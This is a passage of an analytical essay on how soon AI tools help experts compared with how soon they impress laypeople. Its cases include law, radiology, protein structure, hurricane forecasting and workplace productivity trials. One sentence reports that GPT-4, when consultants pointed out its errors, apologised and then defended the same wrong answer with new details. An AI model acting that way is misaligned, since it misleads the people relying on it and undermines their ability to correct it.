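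Regulation also slows adoption. Companies need authorisation to sell medical software, and health services want evidence that it is safe. The MASAI trial reported its workload savings in 2023 but did not report results on missed cancers until January 2026, when the AI it tested was several years old. Law has no equivalent approval process for its tools, but it does have confidentiality rules. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that details sent to an outside AI company may lose the legal protection for conversations between lawyer and client.

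Finally, the tests covered only part of each job. The bar exam doesn't test interviewing clients, finding out what happened or negotiating settlements. Radiologists also advise other doctors, choose the right scan and perform biopsies. If a radiologist spends half the week reading screening mammograms, a 44 percent cut in that work saves 22 percent of the week, which raises productivity by about 28 percent. If screening takes a tenth of the week, the gain is under 5 percent. AI may be worse at the rest of the job, which is a capability problem, and clients and patients may want a human to do it, which is an adoption problem.

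Capability problems weaken both forms of the rule, while adoption problems mainly weaken the strong form. In 2023, lawyers' main problem was capability, because the tools made things up and did little to improve the quality of their work. The tools now invent fewer citations, and trials of the tools show better results, so adoption is probably the bigger problem. In breast screening, AI was good enough by 2023 to save radiologists a lot of mammogram reading, but the rest of their work still limits how much that can change the profession.

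### How the two cases count

Law supports the weak form of the rule, but only tentatively, because the trials used students. The lag to usefulness was two years, from GPT-4's release to March 2025, slightly shorter than in mathematics. The strong form has already failed if *L* is three years, since there was no sign by March 2026 that AI had transformed lawyers' work. If *L* is five years, the strong form is still undecided, because the period runs until March 2028.

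Radiology is a false alarm for the strong form, even if *L* is doubled from the usual five years to ten, because AI has not changed how most radiologists work in the ten years since Hinton's 2016 advice. It is probably a false alarm for the weak form too. The first strong evidence of a benefit came in 2023, seven years after the advice, although some radiologists may have gained earlier from narrower products.

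The starting date is the weakest part of this classification. It rests on a famous researcher's prediction in 2016, when few people outside medicine had seen an AI system read a scan, rather than on many laypeople being impressed by a tool's output. If that date doesn't count as a first lay impression, radiology doesn't test the rule, and the list of failures gets shorter. Anyone who excludes radiology for that reason should apply the same standard to the successes, including mathematics, where the evidence of an early lay impression is also weak.

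## Protein structure and weather forecasting: tools that reached experts first

There is even less evidence that AI tools impressed amateurs early in protein biology and hurricane forecasting than in radiology, but the tools clearly helped experts in both fields. Anyone who waited for amateurs to get excited before predicting that a tool would help experts would have missed both cases.

### From a sequence to a shape

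A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, only 35 percent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, and many entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

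Structure prediction means calculating a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Simulating the forces between the atoms takes too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins. *Starting at Go* recounts that by around 2010, researchers had begun to look for clues in evolution instead. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other shrinks, so the two tend to change together across related species. A program that compares many versions of a protein can therefore guess which parts of the chain touch.

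DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 starts from such a comparison. It builds a table with a row and a column for every amino acid, where each cell describes how two of them relate, and revises the table repeatedly to make the distances consistent. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A second stage turns the table into positions for the atoms, and the program feeds the result back through the network to refine it. DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank and on the most confident of its own predictions for about 350,000 other sequences.

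The test came in 2020 at CASP, a competition that has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not yet released. Teams typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and can't look up the answers. The main accuracy score is GDT_TS. A program lays the prediction over the true structure, measures how far each amino acid is from its proper place, and calculates

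GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, *P*₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of its amino acids within the four distances scores about 84. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92.

Jumper and colleagues also report the median error in the predicted protein backbones, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. It was 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the entries, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of AlphaFold 2's models were essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

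### How biologists took it up

Specialists had noticed DeepMind's work two years earlier. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a 2022 paper on herpesvirus proteins, says the first AlphaFold "rocked" the structure prediction community in 2018. Newspapers covered the 2020 result, but they were mostly relaying the experts' excitement. Laypeople can't tell a correctly folded protein from a wrong one, so the headlines are poor evidence that the result itself impressed them. If the headlines do count, the case fits the weak form of the rule, with a lag of about eight months between the coverage and July 2021, when DeepMind released the program and its predictions for human proteins.

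The herpesvirus paper is an example of how quickly AlphaFold 2 spread beyond specialists in structure prediction. Within about a year of its release, immunologists were using it to model two viral proteins whose structures nobody had determined by experiment. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2. The prize is strong evidence that experts value the tool, but it doesn't show how much the tool has sped up their research.

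The inequality for when AI saves programmers time, *c* < *p* × *w*, also explains why biologists could benefit so soon. Finding a structure without the tool (*w*) takes months or years, so even a prediction that is often wrong can be worth checking. AlphaFold 2 also reduces the time spent checking (*c*) by giving each amino acid a confidence score. Jumper and colleagues compared these scores with the true accuracy of nearly 10,800 protein chains and found that they matched well on average, with a correlation of 0.76. A biologist can therefore rely on a core with high scores and ignore a loop with low ones. Lawyers using ChatGPT had no such scores, and it wrote real and invented citations in the same confident style.

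AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one fixed shape, although many proteins change shape as they work. It also doesn't place metal ions or drug molecules, though for one CASP target it correctly predicted the pocket around a zinc ion. Biologists still need experiments because they can't work out everything a protein does from its shape alone.

Specialised tools have kept growing. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reports that Biohub, a research institute, released a prediction model in May together with 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says the system can compress years of protein research into hours or days, but that is a developer's promise. The number of structures is also weak evidence of how many biologists use them.

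AlphaFold 2 quickly transformed the work of people who had spent their careers predicting protein structures, because it did most of what they were trying to do. It has been useful to biologists in general since 2021, but there is much less evidence that it has transformed most of their work.

### Forecasting weather from examples

Simulating the physics works well for the weather, though it was too hard for proteins. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and assigns each one a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. It then uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate these values a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast.

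A learned model also moves forward in steps, and one can write both kinds as

next weather = *F*(current weather)

In a physical model, scientists derive *F* from the laws of physics. In a learned model, *F* is a neural network. Its developers give it the weather at many past moments and adjust it until its output is close to what happened next. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms.

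Training takes a lot of computing, but the finished model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Forecasters can therefore see 1,000 possible futures for each storm, up from 50 in 2025. The extra runs matter most for rare dangers. If a storm has a 1 percent chance of suddenly strengthening, there is a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) that none of 50 runs will show it, but about ten of 1,000 runs will.

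The model works with squares 28 kilometres across, although meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required far more detail. Google DeepMind says nobody fully understands why the coarse squares are enough. Physics is still necessary. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) points out that the AI models trained on a baseline built by physics-based models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report.

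### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

AI weather models have existed since about 2022, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The National Hurricane Center began using them in late June 2025. That October, Google DeepMind's model helped the center warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit the island.

The model's developers tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025 and published the results in *Nature* in August 2026 (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). They found that on average its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind estimates that this is about a decade of normal progress.

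Results from the 2026 season are more convincing, because the model was forecasting storms that hadn't happened yet. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better than the NHC's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength, where the best performer was HCCA, an NHC tool that blends several models and corrects their biases. The figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of the *Nature* paper. That is a possible conflict of interest, but comparing a forecast with the storm's actual path leaves little room for opinion.

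In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the hurricane would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Forecasters still add consistency, which average errors don't measure. A model can move a storm's predicted path back and forth every few hours, which makes it hard to decide whether to evacuate a city. The NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the AI model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped around. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

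Other AI models have had worse problems. Lowry rated the one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts below a simple guess from past averages at predicting storm strength. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that such models persistently tend to underestimate strength. Lowry reports that their correction cut the error to a third when they tested it on storms from 2025.

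AI was therefore useful to hurricane forecasters by the end of the 2025 season. It arguably became transformative in 2026, since an extra day of warning changes what forecasters can achieve. Their daily work has changed less because they already compared and blended many models. Brown thinks the specialist "becomes more important than ever".

### Why the public didn't notice first

DeepMind built both its protein tool and its weather tool for specialists. AlphaFold 2 takes a string of letters standing for amino acids and returns a file of coordinates that most people have no use for. Chatbots reached the public while they were still bad at most professional work, but few laypeople had any reason to try an early protein or weather model.

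Both fields also had a numerical test that experts already trusted. Biologists had CASP, and the NHC compares every forecast with the storm's actual path. These scores measure something very close to what experts need, whereas a bracket can score 0.987 on shape and still not fit its bolts. Developers could therefore train their models towards a useful target, and experts could judge the results without relying on a demonstration.

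The improvements were also hard for laypeople to see. On television, a predicted hurricane path that turns out to be 100 kilometres off looks the same as one that is 200 kilometres off. The NHC narrowed the cone showing where a hurricane may go on its 2026 maps, and The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* says that people who look at the cone are seeing better forecasts without realising it.

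A specialised tool with a numerical test doesn't always help experts quickly, as the slow progress of AI in radiology shows.

### Should the rule cover only general-purpose models?

AlphaFold 2 and the hurricane model each do one kind of work. So did the first Copilot and the machine-learning systems that found patterns in knots, which also helped experts before the public noticed. Anyone can ask a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to attempt work in almost any field. It seems reasonable to limit the rule to general-purpose models, since those are the ones whose unfinished work laypeople see. But the limit also excludes radiology, the clearest false alarm, which makes the rule's record look better.

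Protein design is a borderline case, because general-purpose models have begun to do work that once required specialised ones. The task is to invent a protein that binds to a chosen target, often a first step towards a drug. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five human targets using only reasoning and ordinary code. A laboratory made 322 of them and found that 35, or 10.9 percent, bound to their targets.

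Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that GPT-6.2 proposed the protein shapes, while specialised programs chose the amino acids and which designs were worth making. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for one target, and only one was for another. OpenAI published no data on how tightly the proteins bind or whether they are toxic.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, but a biologist who already uses RFdiffusion has little reason to switch. OpenAI's best internal model was far worse than the specialised program ESMFold2 at predicting structures. It averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93. A score below 0.5 usually means the overall fold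 is wrong.

General-purpose models do better when they can use the specialists' tools. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude models had researched targets, installed and run open-source protein design programs, and ranked the results. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound their targets. Adaptyv Bio, a laboratory that tested them, found that Claude's success rate was higher than those in the lab's public design competitions, one of which drew hundreds of expert protein designers. Much of this success is due to the programs, but an agent that can choose and run them well could save a biologist a lot of time.

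If biologists adopt such agents, a general-purpose model will have helped experts in a field where its work had impressed few laypeople. The rule would fail in that case even if it were limited to general-purpose models. It would be better to limit it to work that laypeople can ask for and react to, even if they misjudge it, such as a web page, a legal brief or a drawing of a house. That would exclude proteins, because almost anyone can now ask a chatbot for one but would need a laboratory to find out whether it binds to anything.

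## Why experts benefit later, and what makes the wait long or short

Biologists had no quick alternative to AlphaFold 2 and benefited as soon as it came out. Mathematicians and experienced programmers waited more than two years after GPT-4 for help with the hard parts of their work. They could already do most of what the early models did, and finding the models' mistakes took time.

### A threshold for each user

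Suppose a correct result is worth one unit. Leaving aside the value of people's time, someone gains from a tool if

*p* − *c* − *u* > *s*

Here *p* is the chance that the tool's result is right, *c* is the effort of asking for and checking it, *u* is the expected harm from errors that nobody notices, and *s* is the person's chance of success without the tool.

In a hypothetical task, a novice working alone succeeds 20 percent of the time and an expert 95 percent. If we ignore *c* and *u*, a tool that succeeds 60 percent of the time triples the novice's success rate, but an expert who relied on it would do much worse. A tool that succeeds 97 percent of the time helps both, but the expert gains only two percentage points, and that gain disappears if *c* and *u* add up to more than 0.02.

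The time needed to get from 60 to 97 percent is easier to work out in odds, the number of successes per failure. A tool at 60 percent has odds of 1.5, and one at 97 percent has odds of about 32.3. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(32.3 / 1.5) ≈ 4.4

If the odds double every eight months, experts benefit about three years after the tool reaches 60 percent. This wait is close to the lags in mathematics and programming, but the eight-month figure is an assumption, so the match isn't evidence for the model. METR's data on programming suggest a faster pace. In the curve METR fits, the odds that an agent completes a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*b*, where *h* is the agent's time horizon. If *b* is 1, the odds double whenever *h* doubles. The time horizon has doubled about every four and a half months since GPT-4, which would shorten the wait to 20 months.

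A layperson who can't recognise a tool's failures may think it is close to perfect at 60 percent. They then have little reason to notice the 4.4 doublings that matter to the expert.

### How checking changes the wait

So far the expert has had to accept the tool's answer or do without it. If a check reliably shows whether the answer is right, the expert can keep the good answers and redo the rest by hand. With a tool at 60 percent, the expert's success rate becomes

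0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98

An expert with a mediocre tool and a good check therefore does better than an expert alone. The tool is worth using if it saves time. As in the section on programming, it does so when asking and checking take less than *p* × *w*, where *w* is the time the work takes by hand.

If asking and checking take a tenth of *w*, any tool that is right more than a tenth of the time is worth using, so the expert doesn't have to wait. If they take 70 percent of *w*, the tool has to be right more than 70 percent of the time, which happens about five months after it reaches 60 percent. If they take 90 percent, the wait is 21 months. A proof checker such as Lean, or a good set of software tests, can shorten the checking and so let experts benefit sooner, even if the model doesn't improve.

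Hidden errors have the opposite effect. An expert who fails often knows it, because the proof won't close or the search turns up no precedent. A language model may instead return a confident wrong answer. Suppose nobody checks the tool, each wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, and the expert's own failures are harmless because they are visible. The expert then gains only if

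*p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) > 0.95

This requires a tool that is right more than 99.5 percent of the time. Reaching that level from 60 percent takes 7.2 doublings, or nearly five years.

### Experiments on who gains

The early workplace studies fit this model fairly well. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With it, they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reported a 34 percent gain for novices.

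According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials, the company's assistant was trained on conversations handled by its successful staff. It could therefore pass on to beginners what the best workers already knew. Users seem to have retained some of this knowledge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that when the assistant went down, people who had used it still handled chats faster than before it arrived.

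Experts can also lose from a tool whose suggestions are good. In a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, Ni, Wang and colleagues (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026) tested an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days. Workers with low ratings before the experiment gained the most. The top fifth received worse ratings than before, and more of their customers came back. These workers handled several chats at once, and using the assistant kept them away from each chat for longer, so they replied more slowly. This delay would fall under *c* in the model above, although it doesn't come from checking.

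Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group in an experiment with 758 people. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, reports that on tasks within the model's ability, below-average consultants improved by 43 percent and above-average ones by 17 percent. On a task the researchers set just beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it. Dell'Acqua explained that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

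The two kinds of task seemed about equally hard, so the consultants couldn't easily tell that *p* had fallen. They were professionals in their own field but close to laypeople in judging the model. Questioning the model didn't help much either. In another study the guide describes, more than seventy consultants checked GPT-4's answer to a business problem. When they pointed out errors, the model tended to apologise and then defend the same answer with new details.

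Several other studies found that weaker workers gained more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites three field experiments at large firms in which an AI coding assistant helped developers complete more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. *Verified, not generated* cites a study in which inexperienced online sales staff gained nearly six times as much as experienced staff.

AI has widened the gap in other settings. *Verified, not generated* points out that in the studies where weaker users caught up, the AI either had expertise they lacked or worked on tasks it did reliably well. In the studies where the gap widened or people did worse, the users had to decide for themselves what to accept. In one experiment, for example, entrepreneurs in Kenya got open-ended business advice from an AI and had to choose which advice to follow. Someone who already runs a good business is probably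 better at ignoring bad advice.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people comparable to early-career professionals taught themselves a technical subject, with or without a language model. The model raised performance on average, but the gains varied widely depending on how well people could get useful answers from it, filter them and verify them. People who were poor at this gained little or did worse than they would have without AI. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gains, so the people who benefited most were better at using AI, which is different from expertise in the subject.

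### Have the gains moved towards experts?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest dataset on newer tools, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model used each transcript to rate how well the user understood the task and to judge whether there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, that the session had achieved the user's goal. Novices' sessions met this standard 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

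Expertise here means understanding the task. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Job titles mattered much less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem was nearly as good as mastery.

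These figures are success rates and don't measure gains. A novice who succeeds 15 percent of the time at something previously impossible may gain more than an expert who succeeds 30 percent of the time at something routine. The model's ratings could also be partly circular. They took into account whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that is going badly may make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions on similar work of similar value but did not run a trial.

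The data suggest that *p* depends on the user as well as the tool. Raising *p* from 15 to 30 percent takes about 1.3 doublings of the odds. At eight months per doubling, a novice would have to wait ten months for the results that a user who understands the task gets now.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the agent in Cursor, the code editor from METR's first trial. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published on Cursor's own website, that companies merged 39 percent more code changes after the agent became the default, and that experienced developers planned more before coding. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. The difference is small, and could reflect either better requests or less careful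 checking. Companies didn't undo more of the changes in the following six months, which is some evidence against careless checking. The comparison group had only eight organisations.

Experts probably get a larger share of the gains than they did in 2023, because agents now take on work big enough for a clear specification to matter. But the evidence is indirect. The older studies measured gains from assistants that suggested replies or lines of code, while the newer ones mostly measured how well people worked with agents. No study here tested the same novices and experts with both an old and a new model on the same tasks.

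In the simple model, novices still gain more than experts even after the tool surpasses both. Once the tool reaches 97 percent, the expert gains 2 points and the novice gains 77. Experts can gain more only if their knowledge makes the tool work better or if the time it saves them is worth more. Both seem likely in programming, where an experienced engineer's time is expensive and a vague request can send an agent in the wrong direction for hours.

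### When laypeople and experts judge the same work

Some experiments ask people to judge AI's output without telling them who made it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and used the first five it produced for each. Davis (2024) reports in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that participants were slightly worse than chance at telling the AI poems from real ones, and that a separate group tended to rate the AI poems higher. About 90 percent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think the AI poems did well because they were easier to understand. People who explained their guesses said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems.

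Davis, a computer scientist, found the AI poems staggeringly banal. Nearly all of them used a regular beat and simple rhymes. You can sort about 88 percent of the poems correctly by attributing to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, every poem that is a single couplet, and every poem in four-line verses with the most common rhyme schemes. A few examples would probably have taught the participants to do much better. Participants who reported more experience of poetry did not do measurably better than the rest, but the study had no panel of professional poets. It shows how easily AI verse impressed laypeople in 2024, but is only weak evidence of what experts would have thought.

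People also tend to assume that a human made whatever they like. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of 230 people who had rated each of Porter and Machery's poems before guessing its author. For each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote the poem, whoever had written it. The researchers also analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 people tried to tell AI pictures from human ones. The median score was 60 percent, and people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. People who can't judge technique may rely on enjoyment instead, and they can enjoy AI work well before it is good.

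Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared lay and expert judges. Three AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

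When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the experts preferred the AI passage for writing quality about 27 percent of the time and the general readers about 57 percent. These percentages come from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, where 1 means no preference and a higher ratio favours AI. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI passage 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent, based on odds ratios of 1.87 and 5.42.

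The experts' share of AI choices therefore rose by about 31 points and the general readers' by about 13. This supports a weaker version of sil's claim that laypeople can't see much improvement in later models. The general readers did notice the difference, but they had liked the AI passages from the start, so their opinion had less room to change. They also hardly agreed with one another. Before fine-tuning, their agreement score for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

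A related paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examined the reasons judges gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned clarity, flow and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and how the sentences worked. A fluent language model does well by the lay judges' standards almost automatically. Fine-tuning removed clichés, which the experts disliked, along with other faults.

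The passages were short, and the experts who judged them had also written the human ones, though nobody judged their own. A more important limit on the rule is that experts can like a tool's output without benefiting from the tool. Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author. A publisher might be pleased to get a novelist's style so cheaply, but the novelist gains nothing from it. Many writers who learned they had preferred AI passages said they had lost confidence in their judgement.

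### Experts who stop looking

Experts can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a tool after it has become useful. Chen and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both cite earlier research showing that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even a minor one. That research isn't specifically about experts, but experts notice more mistakes. If a tool is right 60 percent of the time, the chance that three test questions produce at least one error is

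1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

The expert sees the error and stops using the tool, while a novice who asks the same questions may see nothing wrong. If the tool is right 60 percent of the time when the expert stops, and its odds of being right double every eight months, it will be right 92 percent of the time two years later. An expert who hasn't tried it again by then will still be describing the older version to colleagues.

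This may be partly why Gallagher, the architect who tested 13 models, found his profession mostly unaware of what AI could draw. He avoided the mistake by giving each new model the same job. The mistake also affects the evidence for the rule, because if many experts are describing a model they tried a year or two earlier, surveys and testimony will make it seem that a tool became useful later than it did.

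People can distrust a tool and still keep using it. *Who the Agent Rewards* cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84 percent of developers had adopted AI tools but only 29 percent trusted their accuracy. Experienced developers were the most suspicious, with 20 percent highly distrusting the tools and 2.6 percent highly trusting them. Most experienced developers still used the tools daily. A developer who keeps using and checking a tool will find out when it improves. Research that Ni and colleagues cite suggests that people are also more willing to keep using an algorithm if they can adjust its output, which is easier with a short program than with a finished picture.

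### Why useful tools spread slowly

After a tool becomes useful, a field may still take years to change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who doubt that AI will soon automate research, divide the process into four stages, which *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. During adoption, people and firms choose to use the product. During diffusion, organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to go through all four stages, partly because each stage depends on lessons from the next.

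The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes injure people, and they build on work that began about twenty years earlier. Tests can also misrepresent how well a tool will work in practice. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

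Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, which was one of the reasons AI slowed down the developers in METR's study. A model can't learn such knowledge from public text. A new employee picks it up over months by asking colleagues, but a firm has to work out what it is before an agent can use it.

Figures on AI use support the idea of a slow start. *Lab vs. Life* cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 Danish study of eleven occupations in which users reported saving about 2.8 percent of their working time. Both sets of figures predate the agents that experienced programmers found useful, so they are poor evidence about 2026. In August 2026, though, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been wrong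 about timelines because "the economy just has so much inertia". Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, notes that the remark also serves to reassure a worried public.

Speeding up one task can leave another as the bottleneck. MIT Sloan describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The number of products did not rise in proportion. If writing code were a third of the work of releasing a product, doing it 2.8 times as fast would speed up the whole release by only 27 percent.

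*Lab vs. Life* suggests two replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, so that firms don't have to reorganise around it, and companies that adopt it quickly may drive out those that don't. Programming gives these replies some support. If one accepts the earliest dates, AI tools went from useful to transformative for experienced developers in about two months. In mathematics, the change took eight to thirteen months. Lawyers have had useful tools for 21 months with no sign of a transformation, and in radiology it still looks possible that the change will take decades. A mathematician or programmer can often start using a tool without anyone's permission, whereas a hospital has to buy it, test it and decide who is responsible when it fails.

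### The cases compared

| Field | Checking a result | Cost of a missed error | Text or code? | Training data | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Slow by hand, quick in Lean once someone has read the statement | Usually low: a withdrawn proof | Yes | Plentiful papers; Lean can mark new attempts | Individuals decide |
| Programming | Tests catch many errors; reviewers must catch the rest | Often low, since one can fix and rerun | Yes | Vast amounts of public code | Individuals and firms decide quickly |
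| CAD | Shape is easy, fit and tolerances are hard | High once someone cuts metal or builds | Mostly | Many designs are private | Firms need records and approvals |
| Machine-learning research | Scores are quick, good questions take months | Wasted computing and time | Code yes, judgement less so | Many papers, few accounts of failures | Fast inside AI companies |
| Law | Minutes to find a case, longer to check what it means | Fines and lost cases | Yes | Public judgments, confidential client files | Liability and confidentiality slow it |
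| Radiology | Sometimes years of follow-up | A missed cancer | No, mostly images | Many scans, few of rare diseases | Authorisation, trials and liability slow it |
| Protein structure | Confidence scores help; experiments are slow | Usually low: a failed experiment | Letters in, coordinates out | About 100,000 known structures | Laboratories decide |
| Hurricane forecasting | Days | High, but forecasters compare several models | No, measurements | Long weather records, nearly 5,000 storms | One agency can decide |

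How fast a field changes seems to depend least on whether experts can put their work into text or code. Lawyers produce almost nothing but text, yet their work has changed slowly. Experts in protein structure and hurricane forecasting benefited early, though their fields deal mostly in numbers. Text and code matter more for laypeople's first impressions, because they let people try a chatbot on a field's work.

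Radiology and hurricane forecasting are the most useful pair to compare because both used specialised AI systems, had plenty of data, and involve errors that can kill people. But forecasters learn within days whether a model was right, and they can run a new model alongside the old ones without relying on it. In breast screening, researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers that AI had missed. This suggests that quick feedback can shorten the wait even when errors are dangerous, although the hurricane centre also faced fewer regulatory obstacles.

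Law and programming both consist largely of text, but a programmer can run tests on an agent's work, while a lawyer has no test that shows whether an argument will persuade a judge. Lawyers also face penalties for errors, whereas programmers can often fix theirs the same day. Either of these differences, or the rules on confidentiality, could explain why law has changed more slowly.

With eight fields and five possible causes, many explanations fit equally well, particularly when the outcomes are already known. Still, under the threshold model, better checks should matter most in the unfinished cases. An engineer could benefit from today's CAD agents much sooner if software reliably tested tolerances and assembly before anyone made the part. Machine-learning researchers would need a quick way to tell a good question from a bad one, which is much harder to build.

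## How well the pattern predicts

Radiology is the only false alarm among the eight fields compared so far, although many technologies have impressed people and then stalled. Speech recognition, an older example, is a second false alarm.

### Speech recognition

Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on machines that hold spoken conversations, recalls in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that in the 1990s he and many colleagues expected people to converse naturally with machines within a few years, and that they kept making the same prediction for decades. Companies raised money and launched products, but meeting the expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology". Bill Gates was perhaps the most persistent optimist. In public predictions dating back to 1997, which someone collected in 2005, he variously said that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003,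 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015.

If *L* is five years, the wait was about six times as long as the rule predicts. The speech systems of the 1990s kept improving, as the rule assumes, but the promises came true only after other methods replaced those systems. A layperson watching an early demonstration could not have known that other methods would be needed, and many experts didn't know it either.

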